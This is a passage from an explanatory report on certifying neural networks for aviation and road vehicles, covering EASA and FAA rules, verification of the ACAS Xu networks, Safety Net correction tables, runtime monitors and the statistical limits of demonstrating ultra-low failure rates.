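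The system has little time to find a sign. At 30 knots, an aircraft travels about 46 meters during the pilot's three-second reaction time and needs another 20 meters to stop. If the system must work from 85 meters away, this leaves about 1.2 seconds for detection. The design uses 12 images and issues a warning if the network finds the sign in at least six of them, so it fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the probability of missing the sign in one image, and the misses are independent, then:

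P(no warning) = Σ C(12, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(12−k), for k = 7 to 12

Here C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The result equals the target of two in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, so a network that misses one image in ten would be acceptable and would miss about one sign in 20,000.

An earlier study of the same system used a different approximation, requiring only five detections and letting the network miss 19 percent of images. Under Pai's formula, those values would lead to about four missed signs in 10,000, twice his target.

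The assumption of independence matters even more. Under the same formula, a network that missed one image in 50 would fail on fewer than one taxi operation in a billion. That result is not credible, because the 12 images show the same sign, in the same light, within about a second. If glare hid the sign in all 12 images on one taxi operation in 1,000, the average miss rate would rise only from 10 percent to 10.1 percent, but the system would fail on at least one operation in 1,000, five times the limit.

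Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but says that the formula only sets the requirement and that developers must verify the finished system with realistic sequences. This is a reasonable way to use the formula. The 10 percent requirement gives developers a clear goal, but meeting it does not show that the system meets its original target. They have to test the system directly against that target on whole sequences, which takes far more data than a count of individual images suggests. Pai also leaves false alarms for later work and says the present requirements are too optimistic without them.

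### Feasible criticality levels

EASA does not yet accept neural networks for the most critical functions. AI components may not initially contain items at levels A or B, which correspond to catastrophic and hazardous failures. EASA will accept levels C and D for supervised learning, but only level D for learning without labels, because some of the methods for checking this kind of learning are even less mature.

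Manufacturers can sometimes develop one part of a conventional system to a lower assurance level because an independent part backs it up. EASA does not currently allow this reduction for items inside an AI component. A runway detector could therefore give a pilot extra information where its failure would be classified as major at worst, but it could not provide the essential guidance for landing in fog.

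Published demonstrations stay within the same range. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a certification approach for low-criticality uses and a runway-sign classifier that its developers call certifiable at level C. They argue that the classifier reaches that level by using two networks of different design, but EASA's restriction on reductions might not allow this argument. Pai's example is even less critical. These studies make levels C and D look feasible, but a research team's argument does not amount to an authority's approval, and none of the studies shows how to reach level A.

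### The state of the rules

EASA has applied its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. These conditions let a manufacturer seek approval before general rules exist, but each project may have to settle its methods separately.

EASA published the first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025. It responds to the European Union's AI Act and covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on September 10 that the comment period had closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses.

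A second EASA proposal will adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that the agency planned it for 2026. This will be a large task because the rules EASA lists as affected range from pilot licensing and air traffic control to airports and ground handling.

The concept paper is further along than the rules. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue and took comments until August 12. It adds level 3 automation and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. It also covers symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit facts and rules. Instead of a pilot's constant attention, level 3 could rely on a remote person who steps in when the system raises an alert, or on an independent system that takes over the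 supervision.

Under the draft, according to mefby, a system that clearly makes operations safer overall could also qualify for an assurance level one step lower, unless its failure would be catastrophic. This could help useful systems enter service sooner. But a lower level requires less evidence about the system's own errors, and the system's safety benefit is hard to establish before anyone has used it. EASA therefore proposes letting a system run in "shadow operations" to collect data.

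The FAA has published less technical detail. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn, and it recommends starting with lower-risk uses. The roadmap is a plan for developing methods and does not provide a way to show compliance. In October 2026, *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Neophytides, 2026), co-written by a Boeing researcher, still described both agencies' guidance as evolving.

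Manufacturers also need an industry standard comparable to DO-178C. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing one together, under the numbers ARP6983 and ED-324. Pai, whose work contributed to the effort, reported in 2025 that the standard had not yet been published. EASA plans to use this work to complete its own guidance, so delays to the standard can also delay the detailed methods that applicants need.

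### Road vehicles and industrial equipment

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a comparable document for car manufacturers. It extends ISO 26262 and its companion standard to components that use AI. Manufacturers derive safety requirements for the component, manage its data throughout its life and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. This is close to EASA's approach, but the design domain is harder to define because public roads are less predictable than runways, which have standard markings and published positions.

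For industrial equipment, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses how to combine AI with functional-safety standards such as IEC 61508. It sorts AI technologies into those that existing standards can cover, those for which extra methods could fill the gaps, and those for which no adequate methods are known. International committees have been developing a fuller specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, from this work.

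Neither document removes the need for a calculation like Pai's. He reviews several pedestrian detection studies that connect a network's performance to the car's safety, and finds that they explain little about how to derive the numerical requirements from the safety target.

### The objection that process does not prove reliability

Critics object that a manufacturer could follow every step of the W-shaped process and still produce a network that fails too often. Advocates answer that regulators also accept ordinary software on the basis of its development process. Pai notes that the standards for airborne software intentionally avoid failure probabilities. Rejecting networks because their process does not yield a failure rate would hold them to a standard that no flight-control program has met.

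The answer is reasonable but incomplete. Pai also expects regulators to require numerical performance targets for learned components in addition to a controlled process, so networks would face a stricter test than conventional code in that respect.

Certification provides better evidence for ordinary software than for neural networks. Reviewers of ordinary code can compare each part with a written requirement and correct the mistakes they find. Developers of a network expect some errors to remain, and may accept one missed image in ten. Retraining the network to correct one error can create others. Regulators also have decades of service experience with software written under DO-178C and its predecessors, while EASA cites limited operational experience with neural networks as a reason for excluding them from levels A and B. Part of EASA's framework addresses the risks that remain when nobody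 can fully explain how a network works.

The comparison with ordinary software therefore supports EASA's decision to begin with less critical functions more than it supports an early move to level A. Experience at levels C and D could strengthen the case for level A if manufacturers learn about the systems' errors. When a pilot ignores a misplaced runway outline and lands normally, there is no accident to investigate, so the only evidence of the error may be in the recordings that EASA wants these systems to keep.

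## Proofs, lookup tables and runtime monitors for neural networks

Developers would not need to estimate how often a network errs if they could limit the harm its errors cause. They can prove that its output stays within safe bounds, override its known mistakes with stored correct answers, or add a separate monitor that can take control from it. Researchers have developed proofs and stored corrections most fully for ACAS X, the planned successor to the system that warns airline pilots of an impending mid-air collision.

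### The ACAS X decision table

ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, tells pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, for drones, can also advise a turn. Both choose advisories from a huge table of scores rather than by rules that engineers wrote. To fill the table, engineers built a probabilistic model of how two aircraft may move, with penalties for near collisions and needless alerts, and a computer used it to calculate a score for every advisory in every situation. About once a second, the system looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the best score.

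The table is huge because the number of situations multiplies with each variable. The horizontal system uses the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its relative heading, both speeds, the time left and the previous advisory. Dividing each of these seven variables into just 20 steps would give 1.28 billion situations. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, by Christensen and colleagues, the raw output takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Even after engineers thinned the horizontal table by a factor of about 180, it needed at least 4 gibibytes of memory, while a current flight management computer has about half a gigabyte.

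A table stores a separate entry for each situation, even where thousands of neighboring situations have the same advisory. A network can save space by storing a formula that approximates the boundaries between advisories. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes a design in which 45 small networks replace the tables and take up about 3 megabytes. Each network handles one previous advisory and one range of times. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that compressed networks performed as well as the original table in simulations. But simulations cover only some encounters, and a network that matches the table almost everywhere could still issue an advisory to turn toward the other aircraft in a few situations.

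### What Reluplex proved

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program that could prove statements about such networks for every input in a range. One property it tested was that the network must not report that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The program either proves the property or finds a counterexample, an input that violates the property.

Each of the 45 early ACAS Xu networks has 300 ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it is either on or off. Once the on-off pattern is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰, and every additional neuron doubles the number. Reluplex can rule out large groups of patterns together, which let it handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods. In the worst case, though,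 its running time still grows exponentially with the size of the network. Some of the original checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

The ten properties covered single decisions, but a flight involves a long series of them. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) simulated the networks' advisories second by second and found encounters that ended in a near mid-air collision. In one, the aircraft began more than 60,000 feet apart. After 142 steps, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the other aircraft passed directly behind and the value of its bearing jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. The jump probably caused the near collision. Christensen and colleagues suggest giving networks the sine and cosine of such angles, because those values change smoothly.

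### The present reach of verifiers

Programs like Reluplex, called verifiers, have improved greatly, and their developers compete every year on shared problems. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 questions about the early ACAS Xu networks within the limit of 116 seconds each. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

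The best tools now calculate bounds on each neuron's output, usually on a graphics processor. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the property being checked holds, the tool splits the problem into smaller parts and repeats the calculation on each. The table below shows what this approach can handle.

| Networks | Weights per network | Questions | Most questions settled by one tool |
|---|---|---|---|
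| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Indoor object recognition (MetaRoom) | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 100 | 99 |
| Image classifiers (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 178 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 45 | 36, all of them failures |

These results are impressive, but the questions about images are narrow. Most are about whether a network's answer stays the same when someone slightly changes one picture. In the MetaRoom questions, a camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimeter. An airplane approaching a runway at 70 meters per second covers that distance in about a seventh of a microsecond.

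Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One such network in the competition, which sorts small pictures into ten categories, classified 57 percent of its test images correctly. A verifier could prove for only 35 percent of the test images that the answer was correct and would stay the same if each pixel's brightness changed by up to about 3 percent of the full range.

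Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one such answer out of more than 3,000. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second and gave none.

The competition catches a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. One tool reported proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers, a type of image network, while no other tool managed more than 123. The scoring does not establish whether those proofs are correct. The organizers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. A certification authority could then rely on a small checking program instead of a large verifier.

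### When a proof does not match the computer

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that calculates with exact numbers, but real computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Subtracting 16,777,216 then leaves 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 leaves 1. The result therefore depends on the order of operations, which graphics processors may change from one run to the next.

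Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a verifier whose result is correct for the idealized network can still be wrong about the network as it runs on a computer. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the calculations and change their answers accordingly. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks.

Such networks are deliberately sabotaged, so they show what an attacker could do rather than how often ordinary rounding causes false guarantees. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested both cases on networks that classify small images. For three normally trained networks, he found false guarantees only when the permitted image change was between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual limits of 0.14 to 0.3, his search found none among the test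 images.

Murray then altered the weights of one network so that large numbers that should cancel out left rounding errors behind. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the verifier still guaranteed 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those guarantees were false. For a network trained on color photographs, the same method produced 370 false guarantees, or 7.9 percent of all its guarantees.

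Ordinary rounding therefore seems a minor threat to networks like these, provided nobody has tampered with the weights. Murray also developed a check that accounts for rounding. It rejected every guarantee he had shown to be false and took milliseconds per image, but he tested it only on fairly simple networks.

Another option is to verify the network's program code, as engineers do for some conventional software. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, ran eight leading software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 percent, a wrong verdict on 3 percent, and no verdict on the rest. They could not reliably handle more than one layer of a network at a time, so this option is not ready for use in certification.

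### Building a Safety Net

Even a perfect verifier proves only the properties that someone thought to write down. For ACAS X, the table already gives the required answer for every listed situation, so developers can check all of them. A Safety Net combines a network with a small table of corrections. Christensen and colleagues built theirs for simplified, open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems:

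1. They trained networks to reproduce the table's advisories. They used the whole table for both training and testing, since the networks would never need to generalize to unseen entries. Memorization, normally a fault, was the goal.
2. They ran the networks on every situation in the table and compared each answer with the table's advisory.
3. They stored the correct advisory for every situation that a network got wrong.
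4. In operation, the system searches this store first. If the current situation is there, the system issues the stored advisory. Otherwise, it uses the network's answer.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Hidden layers in each network | 3 layers of 100 neurons | 5 layers of 100 neurons |
| Situations in the table | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average agreement before correction | 99.65% | 97.77% |
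| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

An agreement rate of 97.77 percent would be unacceptable on its own, because it leaves about 800,000 wrong advisories in the vertical system. The stored corrections prevent all of them from reaching the pilot. A less accurate network would need more stored corrections, but the system would be just as safe. Christensen and colleagues therefore argue that the choice of network affects the cost of certification but not whether the system can meet EASA's requirements for checking its output.

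This approach also avoids the weak statistical bounds that EASA otherwise has to consider, because developers check every situation on the list instead of inferring the error rate on unseen situations from a sample.

The exhaustive check can also account for rounding if developers repeat it on the aircraft's own computer, as the W-shaped process requires for ordinary test sets. On a workstation, the vertical system took about 46 millionths of a second per answer, so checking all 36.5 million situations would take less than half an hour. A computer a hundred times slower would finish in about two days. The aircraft's computer would have to perform the operations in the same order every time, or the check would not cover what happens in flight.

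Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB table, which describes a much larger system than the simplified versions they compressed. Their totals are almost a thousand times smaller than the table for the horizontal system and about 18 times smaller for the vertical one. A plain list with one byte for the best advisory in each situation would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the Safety Nets take. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format could shrink the vertical Safety Net to about 20 MiB, which would be only modestly smaller than the plain list.

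The case for compression therefore depends on the full ACAS X, which the demonstration did not cover. Each part of the full horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion situations, compared with about 54,000 in the simplified one. The demonstration shows that the correction method works, but not how large a Safety Net for a real aircraft would be.

A network may not be the best way to compress the table. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes storing it as a diagram of yes-or-no questions with identical branches merged. Such a diagram can reproduce the table exactly, so it would need no corrections. If it were small and fast enough for aircraft computers, there would be much less reason to certify a network here.

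### What the guarantee covers

The Safety Net is guaranteed to issue the same advisory as the table for every situation on the table's grid. Real encounters almost always fall between grid points, so the system rounds each measurement to the nearest listed value. In the horizontal system, the listed bearings are 9 degrees apart, so an aircraft 21,000 feet away and 1,600 feet to one side of straight ahead would trigger the same advisory as one directly ahead. The original ACAS X instead interpolates between the scores of neighboring entries. The Safety Net can't do this because its networks learned only which advisory is best, so it may disagree with the original system between grid points.

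Damour and colleagues partly closed this gap with an earlier Safety Net, built in 2021. They divided the possible situations into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to prove that the network's answers were consistent with the table throughout each box. Where the proof failed, the system stored the table entries for that box. This gives a stronger guarantee, but they had to fix the speeds of both aircraft and consider only one value of the time variable. A finer grid would also reduce the gap, but halving the steps in three variables would make the table eight times as large.

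The simplified systems also leave out much of real flight, and an exhaustive check covers only the situations in the table. The horizontal system assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots, while the standard for ACAS Xu includes speeds up to 600 knots.

The table may also be wrong. Its scores depend on assumptions about how aircraft move and how pilots respond. If engineers assumed that pilots begin a turn within five seconds but many take ten, some advisories would come too late, and the Safety Net would reproduce those late advisories exactly. Christensen and colleagues treat the table as the correct answer, which is reasonable for testing compression. Certifying the whole system would require separate evidence that the table's advisories prevent collisions, such as simulations and flight tests.

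### Why the method fails for camera images

A Safety Net needs a complete list of inputs and the right answer for each, and neither is available for camera images. Even a grayscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions, so nobody could run a network on all of them, let alone store its mistakes.

Most of these images are meaningless noise, but checking only those that could show a runway would require rules for recognizing a runway, which nobody knows how to write. Verifiers can prove that an answer is stable around one labeled image, but they do not check the vast space between labeled images.

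In *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2022) similarly argues that a network's internal calculations are too numerous for methods that enumerate every path through a program. He therefore looks for ways to detect errors while the network is running.

### Runtime monitors and fallback controllers

Valentin's example is a network that uses a camera to estimate how far an aircraft is from the center line of a runway and which way its nose points. A runtime monitor could check this network and switch control to a simpler system when something seems wrong. This fallback might follow a few fixed rules, such as holding the last safe heading and slowing down. Engineers could certify it by conventional methods because its task is limited and needs no network.

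The monitor can check the network's output, its input or both. An output check might reject a position estimate that places the aircraft 20 meters to the side of where it was a tenth of a second earlier, or one that disagrees with satellite navigation. Such checks are easy to understand but miss errors that look plausible. An input check is meant to detect images unlike those used in training.

Input checks are harder to get right. Valentin warns that familiar and unfamiliar images often receive overlapping scores, so any threshold will miss some unfamiliar images or reject some familiar ones. It is also debatable whether new combinations of familiar conditions should trigger the monitor, such as snow at night when the training images include snow by day and clear weather at night, especially if the network handles them well. He proposes training several deliberately different networks and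 treating disagreement among them as a warning, which helps only if they don't all make the same mistake.

The monitor must also act early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose an aircraft is drifting sideways at 2 meters per second. If the monitor takes one second to react, the aircraft drifts 2 meters. If the fallback then takes three seconds to slow the drift to zero at a constant rate, the aircraft drifts another 3 meters. The monitor must therefore detect the problem at least 5 meters from the edge of the runway.

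The failure rate of the combined system is roughly:

(network error rate × share of errors the monitor misses) + (rate of switching × chance that the fallback fails)

Suppose the network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one error in 10,000. If the misses are unrelated to the cause of the error, a dangerous error gets past the monitor once in 100 million hours. But if 1 percent of the network's errors happen when low sun blinds both the network and the monitor, an error gets through about once in a million hours, 100 times as often. The same common-cause problem arises when one fire can destroy two hydraulic systems.

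False alarms add to the risk because each one switches control to the fallback, which can also fail. If the monitor switches once every 100 hours, and the fallback fails dangerously once in 100,000 switches, these failures alone occur on average once every 10 million hours. That rate is 100 times aviation's limit for a catastrophic condition. A more sensitive monitor catches more errors but switches more often, so engineers can't minimize missed errors and fallback failures at the same time.

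A monitor is most useful when it fails for different reasons than the network does. Glare does not affect a monitor that uses radio signals, but one trained on the same camera images as the network may fail in the same conditions. Using different sensors does not guarantee independent failures, since heavy rain could interfere with both. Engineers have to measure how often the monitor misses the network's actual errors, which is harder when the network is good because it makes fewer of them.

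## Can testing show a failure rate of one in a billion?

The less often a system fails, the longer engineers must test it to measure its failure rate. At aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, this would take far longer than any test program.

### The length of a failure-free test

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of p per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is:

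(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

A tester wants a run so long that a system exactly at the limit would almost certainly have failed during it. If the tester accepts a small chance, a, that such a system passes anyway, then e^(−pn) = a, and the test length is:

n = ln(1/a)/p

The confidence in the result is 1 − a, so for 99 percent confidence, ln(1/a) is about 4.6. The table applies the formula to aviation's four severity classes.

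| Tolerated failure rate | Failure-free hours needed for 99% confidence | Time for 1,000 units running without pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours (minor) | 4,600 | 4.6 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours (major) | 460,000 | 19 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours (hazardous) | 46 million | 5.3 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours (catastrophic) | 4.6 billion | 525 years |

The last figure falls to 3 billion hours if 95 percent confidence is enough, and rises to 6.6 billion if one failure occurs during the test. All commercial jets combined have flown fewer than 2 billion hours since 1959. At the 2025 rate of flying, the world's fleet would need 59 years to complete the test.

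The formula also assumes that nobody changes the system during the test and that each condition occurs as often in the test as it will in service. Manufacturers avoid such tests for hardware by combining the failure rates of individual parts, but that method does not work for design or programming mistakes.

### The classic arguments against measurement

Two papers from 1993 argued that no available method could close this gap for software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), both at NASA, examined several ways to shorten the test. They assumed a requirement of one failure in a billion 10-hour missions, or about one in 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

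One shortcut is to use a statistical model to project how much rarer failures will become as programmers remove bugs. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after programmers removed the first bug and on 0.08 percent after they removed the sixth. Butler and Finelli's model predicted that the program would meet their requirement after programmers removed 23 bugs. But at 10 inputs per second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The estimates for five other programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

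Debugging slows down because the bugs that cause errors most often show up first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so test hours from before the repair are weaker evidence about the program that will enter service.

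Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is about one failure in 90 million hours. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and failures coincided far more often than they would have if they were independent. Some inputs are difficult for everyone, so separate teams tend to make mistakes in the same places.

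Testing can't establish that versions fail independently at very low failure rates either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. That is about a thousand times as often as independence would predict, but a 100-year test would probably not reveal any joint failures.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely make decisions. If a system receives one input per day and testers can check one every tenth of a second, they could test it to the same standard in about 16 months. A flight-control computer already handles at least 10 inputs per second, so testing it at that rate saves no time.

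Littlewood and Strigini asked how much confidence a perfect test record should give. Suppose an observer begins by treating every failure rate λ as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, high rates have become less credible, and the probability density of λ is te^(−λt). The chance of another s hours without failure is then:

∫ e^(−λs) × te^(−λt) dλ = t/(t + s), from λ = 0 to infinity

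When s equals t, the chance is one half, so a thousand failure-free hours give only an even chance of another thousand. They give about a one-in-a-thousand chance of another million. An even chance of a billion more hours without failure would require first observing a billion failure-free hours.

An observer can start with more confidence if, for example, the developers used a method that has worked before. If the method has succeeded in all n past uses, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes would give 92 percent, leaving one chance in 12 that the next program misses its target. This is probably too generous, since each success would have to be a program that someone had already shown to be ultra-reliable.

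A system may still be as safe as its maker believes, even though these arguments limit what anyone can show. In a mailing-list discussion quoted by Chambers (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini accepts that most large airliners have, in retrospect, had low accident rates. But he says it is hard to tell at certification whether a particular new type will have one.

Regulators have faced this problem since airliners began to depend on software. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, a senior official at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, conceding that the agency could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified. Some people have since used arguments like those of 1993 to defend DO-178B, the forerunner of DO-178C, for certifying software without a demonstrated failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*,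 reject that use of their work. They think a calculation is useful when it shows that the grounds for confidence are weak.

### Robotaxi miles, injuries and deaths

Driverless cars are easier to test against the standard set by human drivers, whose failure rate is much higher than aviation's limit. The United States has about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. At 25 miles per hour, that is one death per 3.7 million hours, about 270 times aviation's limit of one per billion hours.

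Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, applied the failure-free formula to the death rate of human drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier, the cars must cover 275 million miles, or ln(20)/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take the same fleet 400 years and 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" (abstract reprinted in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier on Security, 2025).

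In a discussion quoted by Chambers, the software researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly. He pointed out that 100,000 cars driving for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini replied that the calculation was about whether to allow mass use. A company with 100,000 cars on the road already has that permission, and its test involves everyone near those cars.

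Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, has since reported 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The table compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance on similar roads. The counts include crashes that were not the robotaxi's fault.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles | Approximate crashes, Waymo and expected |
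|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 180 and 1,020 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 and 440 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 and 58 |

Waymo had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, a difference far too large to be luck. It had 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. That figure is based on only three Waymo crashes, but even if the long-run average for that distance were nine, the reduction would still be about 85 percent.

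Waymo made the comparison itself, using crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and its own estimate of how many human crashes go unreported. A separate study also found a large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. The results may not apply to other roads, since analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

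The evidence on deaths is much weaker. The most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries, so its 95 percent reduction does not measure deaths separately. At the national rate, about three people would have died over 271.3 million miles of human driving. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million, and a single death would raise that requirement to about 435 million. The national rate also includes highways, so it is only a rough guide to city streets.

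Fewer serious crashes probably mean fewer deaths, since similar collisions cause both. That would not hold if the software had a rare fault that caused few crashes but made them unusually deadly. Waymo added about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace it would pass 435 million in the spring of 2027, which could allow a more direct test.

### A proposed certificate for neural networks

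*Bounding the Black Box*, by Natan Levy and Gadi Perl, proposes to certify neural networks against a stated failure probability. A regulator first sets the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of disturbances, ε, within which the network must work. The developer then uses two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to check whether the network meets the limit.

RoMA tests the network around one input at a time:

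1. It takes an image that the network classifies correctly and makes many randomly disturbed copies, keeping every disturbance within ε.
2. It runs the network on each copy and records the highest score given to any wrong category.
3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they do not, it rescales them and checks again.
4. It uses the fitted curve to calculate how likely a disturbance is to push a wrong category's score past a set threshold.

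gRoMA repeats this for many images in one category, such as "pedestrian detected", and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general rule about averages, to calculate how far the true average might be from the measured one. The network passes only if the resulting upper bound is no higher than δ.

The proposal has several strengths. The regulator must state publicly how much risk it accepts, and developers cannot change that figure after seeing their results. The tools do not need access to the network's weights, so an independent laboratory could repeat the test after every update.

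Levy and Perl illustrate the method with an automatic emergency braking system for cars. They set δ at 10⁻⁹ per hour, the figure used in aviation, and divide this budget among three disturbances: glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise in the sensor. They weight the failure probability under each disturbance by how often that disturbance occurs, and the weighted probabilities must add up to no more than δ. For example, if glare occurred in 1 percent of driving time and received half the budget, the probability of failure in glare could be at most 5 × 10⁻⁸.

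The example contains no measured certificate, since Levy and Perl do not report a tested network, a number of images or a calculated bound. They call the example a "structured proof-of-concept" and leave certifying a real system to future work. Their conclusion that the procedure "produces a concrete, auditable certificate" therefore describes what the procedure is meant to do.

The required sample size shows why nobody is likely to produce such a certificate at 10⁻⁹. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that an average of n results is off by more than a margin m in the unsafe direction is at most e^(−2nm²). The necessary number of images is therefore:

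n = ln(1/a)/(2m²)

For a margin of 10⁻⁹ and 99 percent confidence, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. A computer that processed a million images per second would need 73,000 years. Levy and Perl say that developers can calculate this number in advance, but do not give it. They acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative. It applies to any bounded results and does not use the fact that failures are rare. A method designed for rare failures could require only about 4.6 billion failure-free samples, but gRoMA would still need billions of separate, correctly labeled images of pedestrians, because altered copies of the same few images cannot replace them.

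RoMA reduces the work for each image by assuming a normal curve, but that assumption is hard to check at very low probabilities. On a normal curve, a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations above the average. A thousand disturbed copies would usually reach only a little beyond three, so the rest is extrapolation. A curve can fit the middle of the data well and be badly wrong that far out. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found this in records of how vehicles accelerate, where normal curves understated the frequency of deviations beyond five standard deviations by a factor of about 71,000 on average. Network scores may follow the normal curve more closely, but a thousand samples are too few to show whether they do that far out.

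Comparisons with exact answers do not show that RoMA can measure a failure rate of one in a billion. On small collision-avoidance networks for which researchers could calculate the true probability, RoMA was off by less than 1 percent. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but an error just under 1 percent, or 0.01, is nearly ten million times the target of 10⁻⁹. With an error that large, a network that failed on one disturbed image in 200 could appear never to fail.

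Because gRoMA starts from correctly classified images, it also leaves out any pedestrian whom the network misses in the original picture. A network that missed 2 percent of pedestrians could still get an excellent score if disturbances within ε rarely changed how it classified the other 98 percent. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the certificate does not cover disturbances outside ε or situations that nobody foresaw.

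Finally, the limit is a probability per hour, but the tools calculate a probability per disturbed image. A camera that takes 10 images per second takes 36,000 per hour, and the braking system might tolerate one bad image but not ten in a row. Someone would have to relate the two probabilities, as Pai did for airport signs, before comparing the result with δ.

These objections are much weaker for modest targets. For a margin of one percentage point, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 23,000 images, which a developer could collect. RoMA and gRoMA could therefore help check that a network is steady enough for a requirement such as Pai's, which allows it to miss one image in ten. Developers would have to separately count the images it gets wrong even before they are perturbed.

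### Searching for rare failures

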